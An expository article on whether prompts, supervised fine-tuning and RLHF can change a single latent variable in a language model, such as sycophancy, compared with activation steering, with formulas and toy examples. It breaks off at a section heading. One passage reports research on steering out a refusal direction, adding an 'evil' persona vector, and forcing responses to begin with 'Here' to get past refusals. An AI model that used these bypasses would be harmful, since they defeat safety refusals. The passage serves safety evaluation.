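# Limits of prompts, fine-tuning and RLHF for steering specific variables inside a language model

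## Latent variables and the three usual ways of steering a model

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one piece at a time. Developers change their behavior mainly by writing instructions (prompts), training them further on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and training them to score well on a measure of human preference (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). All three methods work through text or scores given to text, and none has a setting for a particular property inside the model. Critics conclude that these methods can change what a model writes but cannot change one internal property without changing others.

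A developer may want a chatbot to flatter its users less without making it colder or more hesitant to tell people they are right when they are. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks for the model's view, and the model replies that the user is brilliant and that the answer is 5. The paper calls the compliment sycophantic praise and the agreement with a false claim sycophantic agreement. It distinguishes both from genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true. The two kinds of agreement look the same because the model repeats the user's number in each, so an instruction to agree less could easily suppress genuine agreement too.

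Even these categories may be too coarse. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes giving way on a verifiable fact from dropping a neutral position to adopt the user's opinion. Making a model "less flattering" could therefore mean changing any of several behaviors, and whether a tool can change only one of them depends partly on whether the model represents them separately.

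### What it means for a model to represent a property

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The computation runs through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a vector of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand of them. This vector is the activation. Each layer updates it in two steps:

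h′ₗ = hₗ + Attn(LN(hₗ))

hₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + MLP(LN(h′ₗ))

Here hₗ is the token's activation on entering layer l. LN rescales the vector, Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Attn and MLP each add their output to the activation, and researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, a vector that an experimenter inserts at one layer also reaches later layers.

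*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines representations as the internal structures a model uses to capture and process information about a concept. Under this definition, an experimenter has to check both that the information is present in the activations and that the model uses it.

Vennemeyer and colleagues checked for presence with a simple subtraction. For each behaviour they averaged the activations over examples that showed it, averaged them over examples that did not, and took the difference:

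w = mean(h, behaviour present) − mean(h, behaviour absent)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space, and the product h·w measures how far a new activation points that way. In the middle layers of Qwen3-30B, these scores separated sycophantic from genuine agreement almost perfectly (above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. So even when the model writes the same words, its activations can differ depending on whether the claim it repeats is true. One could interpret this difference as representing truth rather than sycophancy, but it would serve the developer's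 purpose equally well.

To check whether the model uses the property, the same researchers added w to the residual stream while the model was generating text, and its behaviour changed accordingly. A property that passes both checks is a latent variable, meaning that the model represents it internally and uses it to produce its output. Other candidates are sentiment, a persona, and whether the conversation is a test.

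A latent variable need not be a single direction. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) builds one from eight perpendicular directions in a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned features. At every token, a random process chose which direction to push the model along as it wrote, which makes the eight directions eight values of one variable. Researchers disagree about how often natural variables are single directions. Wehner and colleagues treat linearity as an assumption that a method makes, with curved structures as the alternative.

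### What each tool changes

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by where they act. A prompt changes the input, while SFT and RLHF change the weights, the learned numbers that define the network and stay fixed while it runs.

**Prompts.** A developer might write "do not flatter the user" in the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The model computes activations for those tokens, and attention lets the computation at every later token use them. A prompt therefore changes the model's internal state, often a great deal. But the developer chooses only the words, and the trained network determines which activations change and by how much.

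**Supervised fine-tuning.** The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. For one example the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y the example response, yₜ its t-th token, and π the probability that the model gives to that token after everything before it. The sum runs over the response only. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, developers mask out the prompt so that the model learns to answer users and not to imitate them. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.05 adds 3.0, so training pushes hardest where the example surprises the model. To reduce flattery, the developer would supply responses without praise. The loss then favours everything those responses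 have in common, including their length and their tone.

**RLHF.** Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, contrast SFT, which copies desirable behaviour, with RLHF, which tries to infer the objective behind people's judgments. Training usually begins from a model that has already gone through SFT. People then compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Its loss for one comparison is

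L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the response the person preferred, y⁻ the one the person rejected, and r the score that the reward model gives. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, while a lead of 2 for the preferred response means 0.88 and 0.13. The person records a choice without a reason. If the preferred answer was both shorter and less flattering, nothing in that comparison marks which of the two decided it, and only variation across many comparisons can pull them apart.

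In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward includes a correction, here in the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

R is the reward that training maximises, π is now the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response, ρ is the probability under the model it started as, and β is a positive number set by the developer. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 training subtracts 0.23 from its reward. The average of the logarithm over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far apart two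 probability distributions are. The correction is therefore called the KL penalty. According to *Back to Basics* (2024), the model's text loses coherence without it.

These three formulas contain prompts, responses, probabilities and scores, but not the activation h. The KL penalty, which appears to limit side effects, also works on output probabilities, so it penalizes a change in flattery and a change in warmth equally if they shift those probabilities equally. The absence of h is the formal basis of the complaint about training on outputs.

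It does not prove the complaint, though. Training reaches the weights through the activations, and with well-chosen data the easiest way to lower the loss might be to change one variable and little else. Practitioners disagree about what usually happens. Ostermann and colleagues write that RLHF often changes behaviour globally when the developer wanted targeted changes. Lambert holds that reinforcement learning "can be done surgically", and points to Tülu 3, an open model that kept its abilities on a broad set of tasks after its developers applied reinforcement learning to mathematics prompts alone. That training rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of using human preferences. The task scores show that narrow training can preserve general ability, but they don't show that it changed just one latent variable.

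### Activation steering

The direct method, against which critics judge the other three, changes the activation itself while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, and α is a number that strengthens the property when positive and weakens it when negative. A common choice for v is w, the difference of averages from above. Lambert describes a similar method for making persona vectors, in which a language model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out a trait and one to suppress it, and the researchers subtract the average activations under the suppressing prompts from those under the eliciting ones.

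This method promises precision because its effect on other properties depends on the angle between directions. Let u be the direction of some other property. Adding αv changes the activation's component along u by α(v·u), which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. The two sorts of agreement had a cosine of 0.99 in early layers, so steering one there also steers the other by nearly the same amount. At a cosine of 0.07, steering one has very little effect on the other. Consistent with this, Vennemeyer and colleagues saw steering effects only from around layer 20, where the directions had separated. The guarantee holds only at the layer where the vector is added, since later layers are nonlinear and can mix directions that were separate.

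Steering also depends on text, because someone has to choose the examples used to compute the vector v. If the labels group praise with agreement, v will combine them too. Vennemeyer and colleagues use this to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as a single behavior. A vector computed from coarse labels overlaps with each of the finer directions, so steering with it shifts the model along all of them together.

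### Three senses of fine control

People who call a tool fine-grained may mean any of three things. Output granularity is how narrowly the tool can specify what the model writes. Prompts do this well, since a developer can ask for three sentences in French without adjectives. Selectivity is how well the tool can change one latent variable without changing the others. Strength control is whether the tool can set how much a variable changes as well as the direction.

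A tool can have output granularity but lack selectivity. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content, and fine-tuned five models on the result. The training targeted only style, and the models did become warmer, according to both an automatic measure and human raters, but they also made more mistakes. On four sets of factual and medical questions, the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the increase was 11 points.

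General damage from training probably doesn't explain the errors, because scores on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except in one small model on one test. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than in the originals. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025 preprint) also reports that a system prompt asking two of the models for warmth made them less reliable, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. The researchers measured answers and not activations, so the study doesn't show whether warmth training changed two variables or one that controls both warmth and reliability. Either way, the result is a problem for the developer with the flattering chatbot, because it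 suggests that asking for a different tone can change how readily a model agrees with falsehoods.

Selectivity is harder to measure than warmth. Vennemeyer and colleagues use a ratio of behaviours as a stand-in:

s = (change in the target behaviour) / max(1, largest change in another behaviour)

with both changes in percentage points. The 1 keeps the ratio from exploding when the side effect is close to zero. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour by 16.63 points on average across layers, and the most affected of the other two by 1.02. Praise steering in Llama-3.1-8B was stronger and leaked more, with 38.75 points on target and 7.89 off it. These figures come mostly from arithmetic and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew. On harder questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA the ratio for sycophantic agreement was 4.5. And a ratio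 over three behaviours has nothing to report about a fourth: warmth, which the developer also wanted to protect, was not among them.

The coefficient α controls the strength of steering, but only up to a point. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that the expression of a trait first rises with α and then falls. Prompts, fine-tuning and RLHF also give some control over strength. A prompt can ask for "slightly" or "much" less praise. In fine-tuning, strength depends on the number of passes through the training data. Scores in the warmth experiments climbed steeply over the first two passes and then levelled off. In RLHF, β sets the strength. But the number of passes and β control the whole change that training makes, and can't be set separately for each variable.

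### The criticism as three claims

What passes for one criticism of prompts, SFT and RLHF is really three claims, and they need different evidence:

- Prompts cannot single out a latent variable. Testing this means comparing activations with and without the prompt.
- Training on outputs cannot single one out either. Here the comparison is between the model before training and the model after it.
- Human supervision costs too much. This is a matter of money and labour, and it could be true of a perfectly selective method. A developer who replaced human labellers with a cheap automatic judge would answer it without making training any more selective.

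Papers on activation steering often make versions of these claims in their opening pages to motivate their methods. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) contrasts steering with RLHF, SFT and prompts, and credits steering with "fine-grained control without additional training". The method acts on single dimensions of an activation, so "fine-grained" describes where it intervenes in the network. This is a fourth sense of the word, and it doesn't guarantee any of the other three. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) objects that prompts often need experts to write them, react to small changes in wording, and work by unclear mechanisms. Even if so, a fragile prompt could still be selective. *HyperSteer* (2025) asserts that steering can affect a model in ways that standard prompting cannot.

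*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) presents steering as a possible alternative to SFT, which it says requires a lot of compute. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically needs a lot of human-annotated data, but its introduction also says that steering methods "still struggle to outperform prompting".

Some papers test the claims in their introductions. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) starts from the premise that prompting often gives insufficient control, then compares it with steering on summary writing. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models and similar control in larger ones. Prompts hardly affected the quality of the text, whereas strong steering led to repetition and invented facts. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) varied how finely the target was specified.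 Steering could match or beat prompting at the coarsest of three levels but fell well behind at the two finer ones. This is the opposite of what the introductions suggest, at least for output granularity.

Tests of this kind mostly score whether the text has the requested property and still reads well. Braun and colleagues also checked whether steering one property of a summary changed the others, and found that it generally did not, except that steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative. But a prompt that does well on all these scores may have changed one latent variable or a dozen, and the claim that prompts cannot be selective depends on how many it changed.

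## Mathematical limits of prompts and of training on outputs

Counting the latent variables that a prompt changes requires measurements inside a model. Some limits might be known without them, because they follow from the nature of text or from the loss functions used in training. A proof that neither prompts nor output-based training can single out a latent variable would settle two of the three claims. The existing theorems are weaker than that, and several address a different question.

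### Steered activations that no prompt produces

A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. At a given layer, each prompt produces one activation at its last token, so prompts can produce only isolated points in the continuous activation space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, call the regions between these points "holes" and prove that activation steering almost surely lands in one. "Non-surjective" means that the map from prompts to activations does not reach every point in activation space.

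Counting alone proves that there are holes, meaning activations that no prompt produces. It is harder to show that steering lands in them. A random steering vector does so with probability 1, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has no chance of having only ten decimal places, although there are ten billion such numbers. But developers compute steering vectors from the model's activations on real prompts, and such a vector might move one prompt's activation exactly onto another's.

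The proof extends a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*: two different prompts almost surely never produce the same last-token activation. They consider the squared distance between the activations r of two prompts s and s′ as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are built from smooth operations, which makes D a real-analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single choice of weights that separates the prompts is therefore enough to show that D is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, for instance, one can switch off every layer and give the two tokens different starting vectors. Random initial weights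 then have probability zero of falling in the set where D is zero. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, cannot move a region with positive volume into a set of volume zero. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical vectors.

The same researchers compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collision, meaning no pair whose activations were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the activations of two prompts was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from its activations by trying tokens at each position until one matches. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts.

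Mishra and colleagues replace D with the distance between a natural activation and a steered one:

g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r̃(s; θ) + v)‖²

Here r̃(s; θ) is what the model computes on s just before v is added. For a random v, the proof is short because setting v to zero recovers the earlier case. A difference-of-means vector v is a sum of activations, so it depends analytically on the weights, and the same argument applies if g is nonzero for some choice of weights. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each of the sets that define v. With only one prompt in each, v could equal r(s′) − r(s), and adding it at the last token of s would give exactly r(s′).

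The proof also assumes that prompt lengths vary and that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. Chat models wrap every prompt in the same marker tokens, so the second assumption, as worded, often fails. This probably doesn't affect the result, because a final token common to both sets cancels in the subtraction.

A third theorem covers an adversary who chooses v to make the activations match at one token. The activations almost surely differ again at the next token, because matching them there would require a different vector.

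In two experiments on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, researchers searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations. They steered the models in two ways, by removing a direction associated with refusing harmful requests and by adding an "evil" persona vector, with ten test prompts for each. In the first experiment, they ran SIPIT on the activations. For unsteered activations, the closest token was at a distance of almost zero, and SIPIT recovered the prompt. For steered activations, it always failed at the first token, where even the closest token was far from a match. When the researchers took the closest token at each position regardless, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

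SIPIT is limited to prompts of the original length. The second experiment used longer prompts, which put 1 to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. In Llama-3.2-1B, the distance to the steered activations was smallest with no examples and grew as examples were added, even though the model began to comply at 32 and 64 examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly. When the researchers told the Llama model to copy out a steered response, it did so word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones.

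### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out only exact equality between prompted and steered activations. By the same mathematics, "do not flatter the user" and "don't flatter the user" never produce the same activation either, but that doesn't mean one can't substitute for the other. A developer needs only a state close enough to the steered one to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

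Raw distance wouldn't settle that question, because a latent variable is usually a small part of an activation. Suppose that refusal is the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation. The model starts at (0, 0), steering moves it to (3, 0), and a prompt moves it to (3, 5). The prompt sets refusal to exactly the steered value, but it also changes the second coordinate, so it ends up 5 away from the steered state, while the starting point is 3 away. The growing distances in the experiment with examples fit this picture well. The examples may have changed refusal as much as steering did, along with much else. The distances also fit the researchers' interpretation that the examples work by a different mechanism. Comparing the activations along the refusal direction alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

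The same paper has evidence that text can change behaviour nearly as much as steering can. The researchers forced models to begin their responses with the word "Here" and counted how many of 572 harmful requests they answered without a standard refusal phrase. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share rose from 3.8% to 92.8%, and steering reached 99%. On a version of that model with extra safety training on its activations, forcing the word never worked, but steering worked in 91% of cases. So steering can succeed where one text attack fails, though other texts might have worked. This evidence supports the paper's main conclusion about safety testing, which is that a successful steering attack does not show that users who can only type could do the same. The evidence does not show that prompts cannot change the variable that steering changes.

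The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. If an activation has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, it can take at most 2^32,768 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds this once prompts are longer than about 1,930 tokens, so some prompts must share an activation. This gap in the proof probably doesn't matter in practice, because no search is likely to find such a pair, and Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions in models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits.

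### How much a prompt can change

Other researchers study how far text placed before a question can redirect the model's computation. They often analyze soft prompts and prefix-tuning, which are more powerful than written prompts. A soft prompt replaces the vectors of the prompt's words with vectors chosen freely in training, and prefix-tuning does this at every layer. A prefix can do anything a written prompt can, so limits on prefixes also apply to written prompts.

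Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive one such limit from the attention formula. At each position i, attention gives every token j a weight Aᵢⱼ and outputs a weighted average tᵢ of vectors computed from the tokens. A prefix with a single vector s takes a share aᵢ of the weight:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − aᵢ)Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ + aᵢWs

where W is a fixed matrix. If three words had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half, they keep 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice the weight of the second, and no prefix can alter that ratio within the layer. Changing the weights of the network can.

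In one test of these limits, a one-layer transformer was trained to sort digits in ascending order and then tuned to sort them in descending order. Fine-tuning all the weights succeeded on 85% of test sequences, while prefix-tuning succeeded on none. But in a model trained on four tasks at once, without any sign of which task applied, a prefix could select the right one with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine two known tasks, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. It failed, however, on a counting task that needed new attention patterns, while a small weight update with the same number of trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92%.

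This restriction is mild for steering, because a developer who wants less flattery is usually asking the model to use a variable it already has, which is more like selecting a known task than learning a new one. The second formula resembles activation steering in that it shrinks the ordinary output a little and adds a multiple of a fixed vector, Ws, but a developer who writes prompts in words can't choose that vector.

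The restriction also weakens with depth. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates the result, noting that the fixed ratios hold within one layer and that prefixes in lower layers change what higher layers attend to. Petrov and colleagues derive this effect for a second layer and leave open how far their limits apply to large models. In experiments on language models, *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) finds that prefixes alter attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes alter them more.

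By contrast, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) later proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, get a similar result for a broad class of smooth functions, using a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights. Their soft prompt makes attention imitate a classical statistical method that predicts by averaging nearby data points, so the prompt itself encodes the function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

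These results are compatible with the failure at sorting because they rely on freely chosen vectors or on a network with suitable weights, whereas a developer works with words and a network that someone else has trained. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* shows that even with freely chosen vectors, a one-layer transformer may need exponentially many soft-prompt tokens to memorize a dataset.

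For prompts made of real tokens, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove several limits:

- For some sets of questions, no transformer can be prompted into every possible set of answers, if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with that of the answers.
- A prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the average token, because its influence fades as the answer goes on.
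- A prompt that is long enough swamps the question, so that different questions of the same length and with the same last token get the same answer.
- Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The fading matters most for steering because it suggests a short instruction could lose strength over a long response. The other limits concern the power to force arbitrary answers, which depends on how finely outputs can be controlled. None of these theorems measures how many latent variables a prompt changes.

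*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a Bayesian account of prompting. It treats a pretrained model as a predictor that has learned a distribution over many tasks, and a prompt as evidence that the predictor conditions on. The paper derives limits that only a change of weights can overcome. Its account also implies that prompting for one trait can bring in others that occurred with it in the training text. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that the replies a model predicts are 40% warm and agreeing, 10% warm and frank, 10% cold and agreeing, and 40% cold and frank. Half of all replies agree with the user. If a prompt establishes only that the reply is warm, agreement rises to 80%. A prompt that asks for both warmth and frankness would avoid this, but its writer has to know to guard against agreement.

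### Losses that depend only on outputs

Training has a version of the same problem. Two sets of weights that give the example responses the same probabilities get the same loss in supervised fine-tuning, no matter how differently they compute those probabilities.

A model with two latent variables is enough to show the consequence. Let h₁ be 1 if the user's claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let h₂ be 1 if the user sounds confident and 0 if not. The model's tendency to agree is

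y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

and the developer wants it to depend on truth alone. The training data contain one case, a confident user with a true claim, so the input is (1, 1) and the target is 1. Every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits it perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2).

Gradient descent on the squared error (y − 1)² leads to one of these. The slope of the error is 2(y − 1)h₁ for the first weight and 2(y − 1)h₂ for the second. Because h₁ and h₂ are both 1, the two weights receive the same updates. Starting from (0, 0), they rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. But the model then outputs 0.5 instead of 1 for a hesitant user with a true claim, input (1, 0), and 0.5 instead of 0 for a confident user with a false claim.

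Adding a second example, a hesitant user with a true claim and target 1, fixes this because only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples. The model then also handles a confident user with a false claim correctly, without having seen one. So training on outputs can be perfectly selective when the data separate the variables. In a linear model with n variables, that takes n linearly independent examples. A language model represents many variables, and nobody has a complete list of them, so developers can separate only the ones they think of.

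Some internal differences between models have no effect on their outputs. If one model represents truth as h₁ with a weight of 1, and another represents it as h₁/2 with a weight of 2, they produce the same output for every input. An output loss is therefore the same for both, however much data it covers, though the difference seldom matters to users.

### The same argument for RLHF

For RLHF, one can work out the best possible result directly. Averaged over the model's responses to a prompt x, the reward minus the KL penalty, with ρ as the starting model, is

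Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)]

where both sums run over all responses y. It equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution

π*(y | x) ∝ ρ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are equal, so π* is the optimum. The formula for π* depends only on the starting probabilities, the rewards and β, not on activations. If two responses are equally likely at first, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β is 0.5, then the better response gets a weight of e², about 7.39, against 1 for the other, and so a probability of 0.88. The trained model might reach 0.88 by becoming more honest, by recognizing what labellers prefer, or through a shallow change in its last layer. All three result in the same reward and KL penalty.

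The optimum also carries over correlations from the starting model. Take the four kinds of reply from above and let the reward model give 1 for warmth and nothing for agreement or frankness, again with β at 0.5. A prompt that establishes warmth, RLHF on this reward, and RLHF with a correction lead to these shares:

| Reply to a user with a false belief | At the start | Prompt for warmth | Reward for warmth | Reward for warmth, plus 0.49 for frankness |
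|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, agreeing | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Warm, frank | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Cold, agreeing | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cold, frank | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| All agreeing replies | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Agreement with the false belief rises from 50% to 73%, although nobody rewarded it and the reward model made no mistakes. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this because it keeps the model close to its original behavior, which included agreeing when being warm. An extra reward of about 0.49 for frankness brings agreement back to 50% and still leaves 81% of replies warm. But the reward model can learn this reward only if people compare replies that differ in frankness and prefer the frank ones by roughly the right margin.

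The outcome resembles that of Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training. The calculation shows that a correlation between the two traits in the model's starting behaviour would be enough to produce such a result, even if no single variable inside the model controls both.

### Which solution training picks

However, where training ends depends on the optimizer as well as the loss. Gradient descent is more likely to reach some solutions than others, and this bias could make training more selective than the loss requires.

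In the two-variable model, one of these preferences is for solutions near the starting point. Training on the input (1, 1) changes both weights equally, so the difference between them stays the same. A model that starts at (0.6, 0), already relying on truth, ends at (0.8, 0.2) rather than (0.5, 0.5). It then outputs 0.8 when a hesitant user makes a true claim. This helps somewhat if the pretrained model already relies on the right variable.

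Gradient descent also favors strong signals. Suppose that the model represents confidence three times as strongly as truth, so that the training input is (1, 3). Starting from weights of (0, 0), gradient descent now ends at (0.1, 0.3). Confidence contributes 0.9 of the output and truth 0.1, so a hesitant user with a true claim gets a score of only 0.1. Gradient descent favors the variable that is easiest to use, which may not be the one the developer had in mind. Real networks are not linear and start from weights that already encode a great deal, so the toy model can't predict which tendency dominates in practice, but it does show that a perfect training score is compatible with either outcome.

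A developer can also add a loss term that scores the activations directly. This can remove the ambiguity for the variable the term covers, but the training then no longer relies on outputs alone.

The same ambiguity can arise without training. Suppose the developer computes a steering vector by subtracting the activation for a hesitant user with a false claim, (0, 0), from the activation for a confident user with a true claim, (1, 1). The vector is (1, 1), and adding it raises both variables. If the hesitant examples also include a user with a true claim, the vector becomes (1, 0.5), which still raises both variables but raises the second by only half as much. The vector becomes (1, 0) only when the confident examples also include a user with a false claim. In this case, a difference of averages needs more carefully balanced examples than gradient descent did.

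## What prompts do to a model's activations

Researchers measure what a prompt does inside a model by running the same text with and without the prompt and comparing the activations. They have done this for worked examples, personas, safety rules and formatting instructions. Prompts change activations a great deal, and the change sometimes closely resembles a steering vector.

### Examples compressed into a vector

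Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model will usually answer "Yellow", even without an instruction to name each item's colour. This ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In 2023, two groups looked for where a model represents the inferred task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a few examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and copied the activation at the arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the copy. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples in the prompt. The copied vector could also override examples. When the prompt's examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a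 capitalization task, the model capitalized correctly 77% of the time.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced the same information to particular attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was unclear, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the 10 heads out of 448 with the largest effects. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on queries without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same method raised the accuracy of the larger Llama 2 70B from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models could answer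 when given ten examples. The vector had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers further computation rather than directly writing the answer.

A prompt can therefore make a model compute something very similar to a steering vector. But prompts that specify the same task can work through different parts of the network. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each kind of prompt, only 4 were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. A developer who replaces examples with an instruction may get the same answers while the model uses largely different heads.

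Later work also complicates the idea of a single stored task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector acts like one representative example, which would explain why the method suits simple mappings. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects attention heads by how far their outputs differ from an average prediction. On one task, its ten heads included only two that Todd and colleagues' method selects, but vectors from either set could make the model perform the task.

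### How much changes, and in what way

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran 100 questions through 17 models, with each of 20 system prompts and without a system prompt. They compared the activations with and without each prompt using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that equals 1 when the tokens keep the same relations to one another. They counted a layer as changed if its score fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, persona prompts changed 50% of layers on average, formatting prompts 45%, prompts restricting the subject 26%, safety prompts 7%, and near-empty prompts 5%. Length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts.

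The paper concludes that models register safety prompts without deeply acting on them. CKA cannot establish this because it subtracts the average activation across tokens before comparing. If a prompt added the same vector to every token, as ordinary activation steering does, the score would still be exactly 1. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its researchers turned safety instructions into steering vectors by comparing the activation at a blank space with and without the instruction before it. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the vectors defended against harmful requests better than the instructions they came from. The instructions had evidently produced a useful shift, even if it was too weak to provide an adequate defense by itself.

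Usama and Chang also found that prompts forbidding harmful answers and prompts lifting all restrictions had almost identical profiles across layers, with a correlation of 0.997. These profiles measure how much each layer's activations changed but not in which direction, so two prompts could push refusal in opposite directions and still have matching profiles.

*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026) examines the kind of change a prompt makes to activations, as well as its size. The researchers gave three language models and three vision-language models the same material under different prompts, such as asking for the topic or the emotion of 1,920 short stories. They then looked for the simplest map from the activations under one prompt to those under another. Shifting every activation by one vector, then rotating and rescaling the whole set, accounted for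 much of the change. But only a map that also mixed dimensions came close to reproducing how the second prompt arranged the stories, with those of similar emotion near one another. Inserting this map's output at a single layer also brought the model's answers closer to those it gave under the second prompt.

A single steering vector cannot rearrange activations in this way at the layer where it acts, because it shifts the activations for every story by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. A prompt can change which differences between inputs affect the model's processing, which is a broader change than turning one variable up or down.

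### Which tokens a prompt affects

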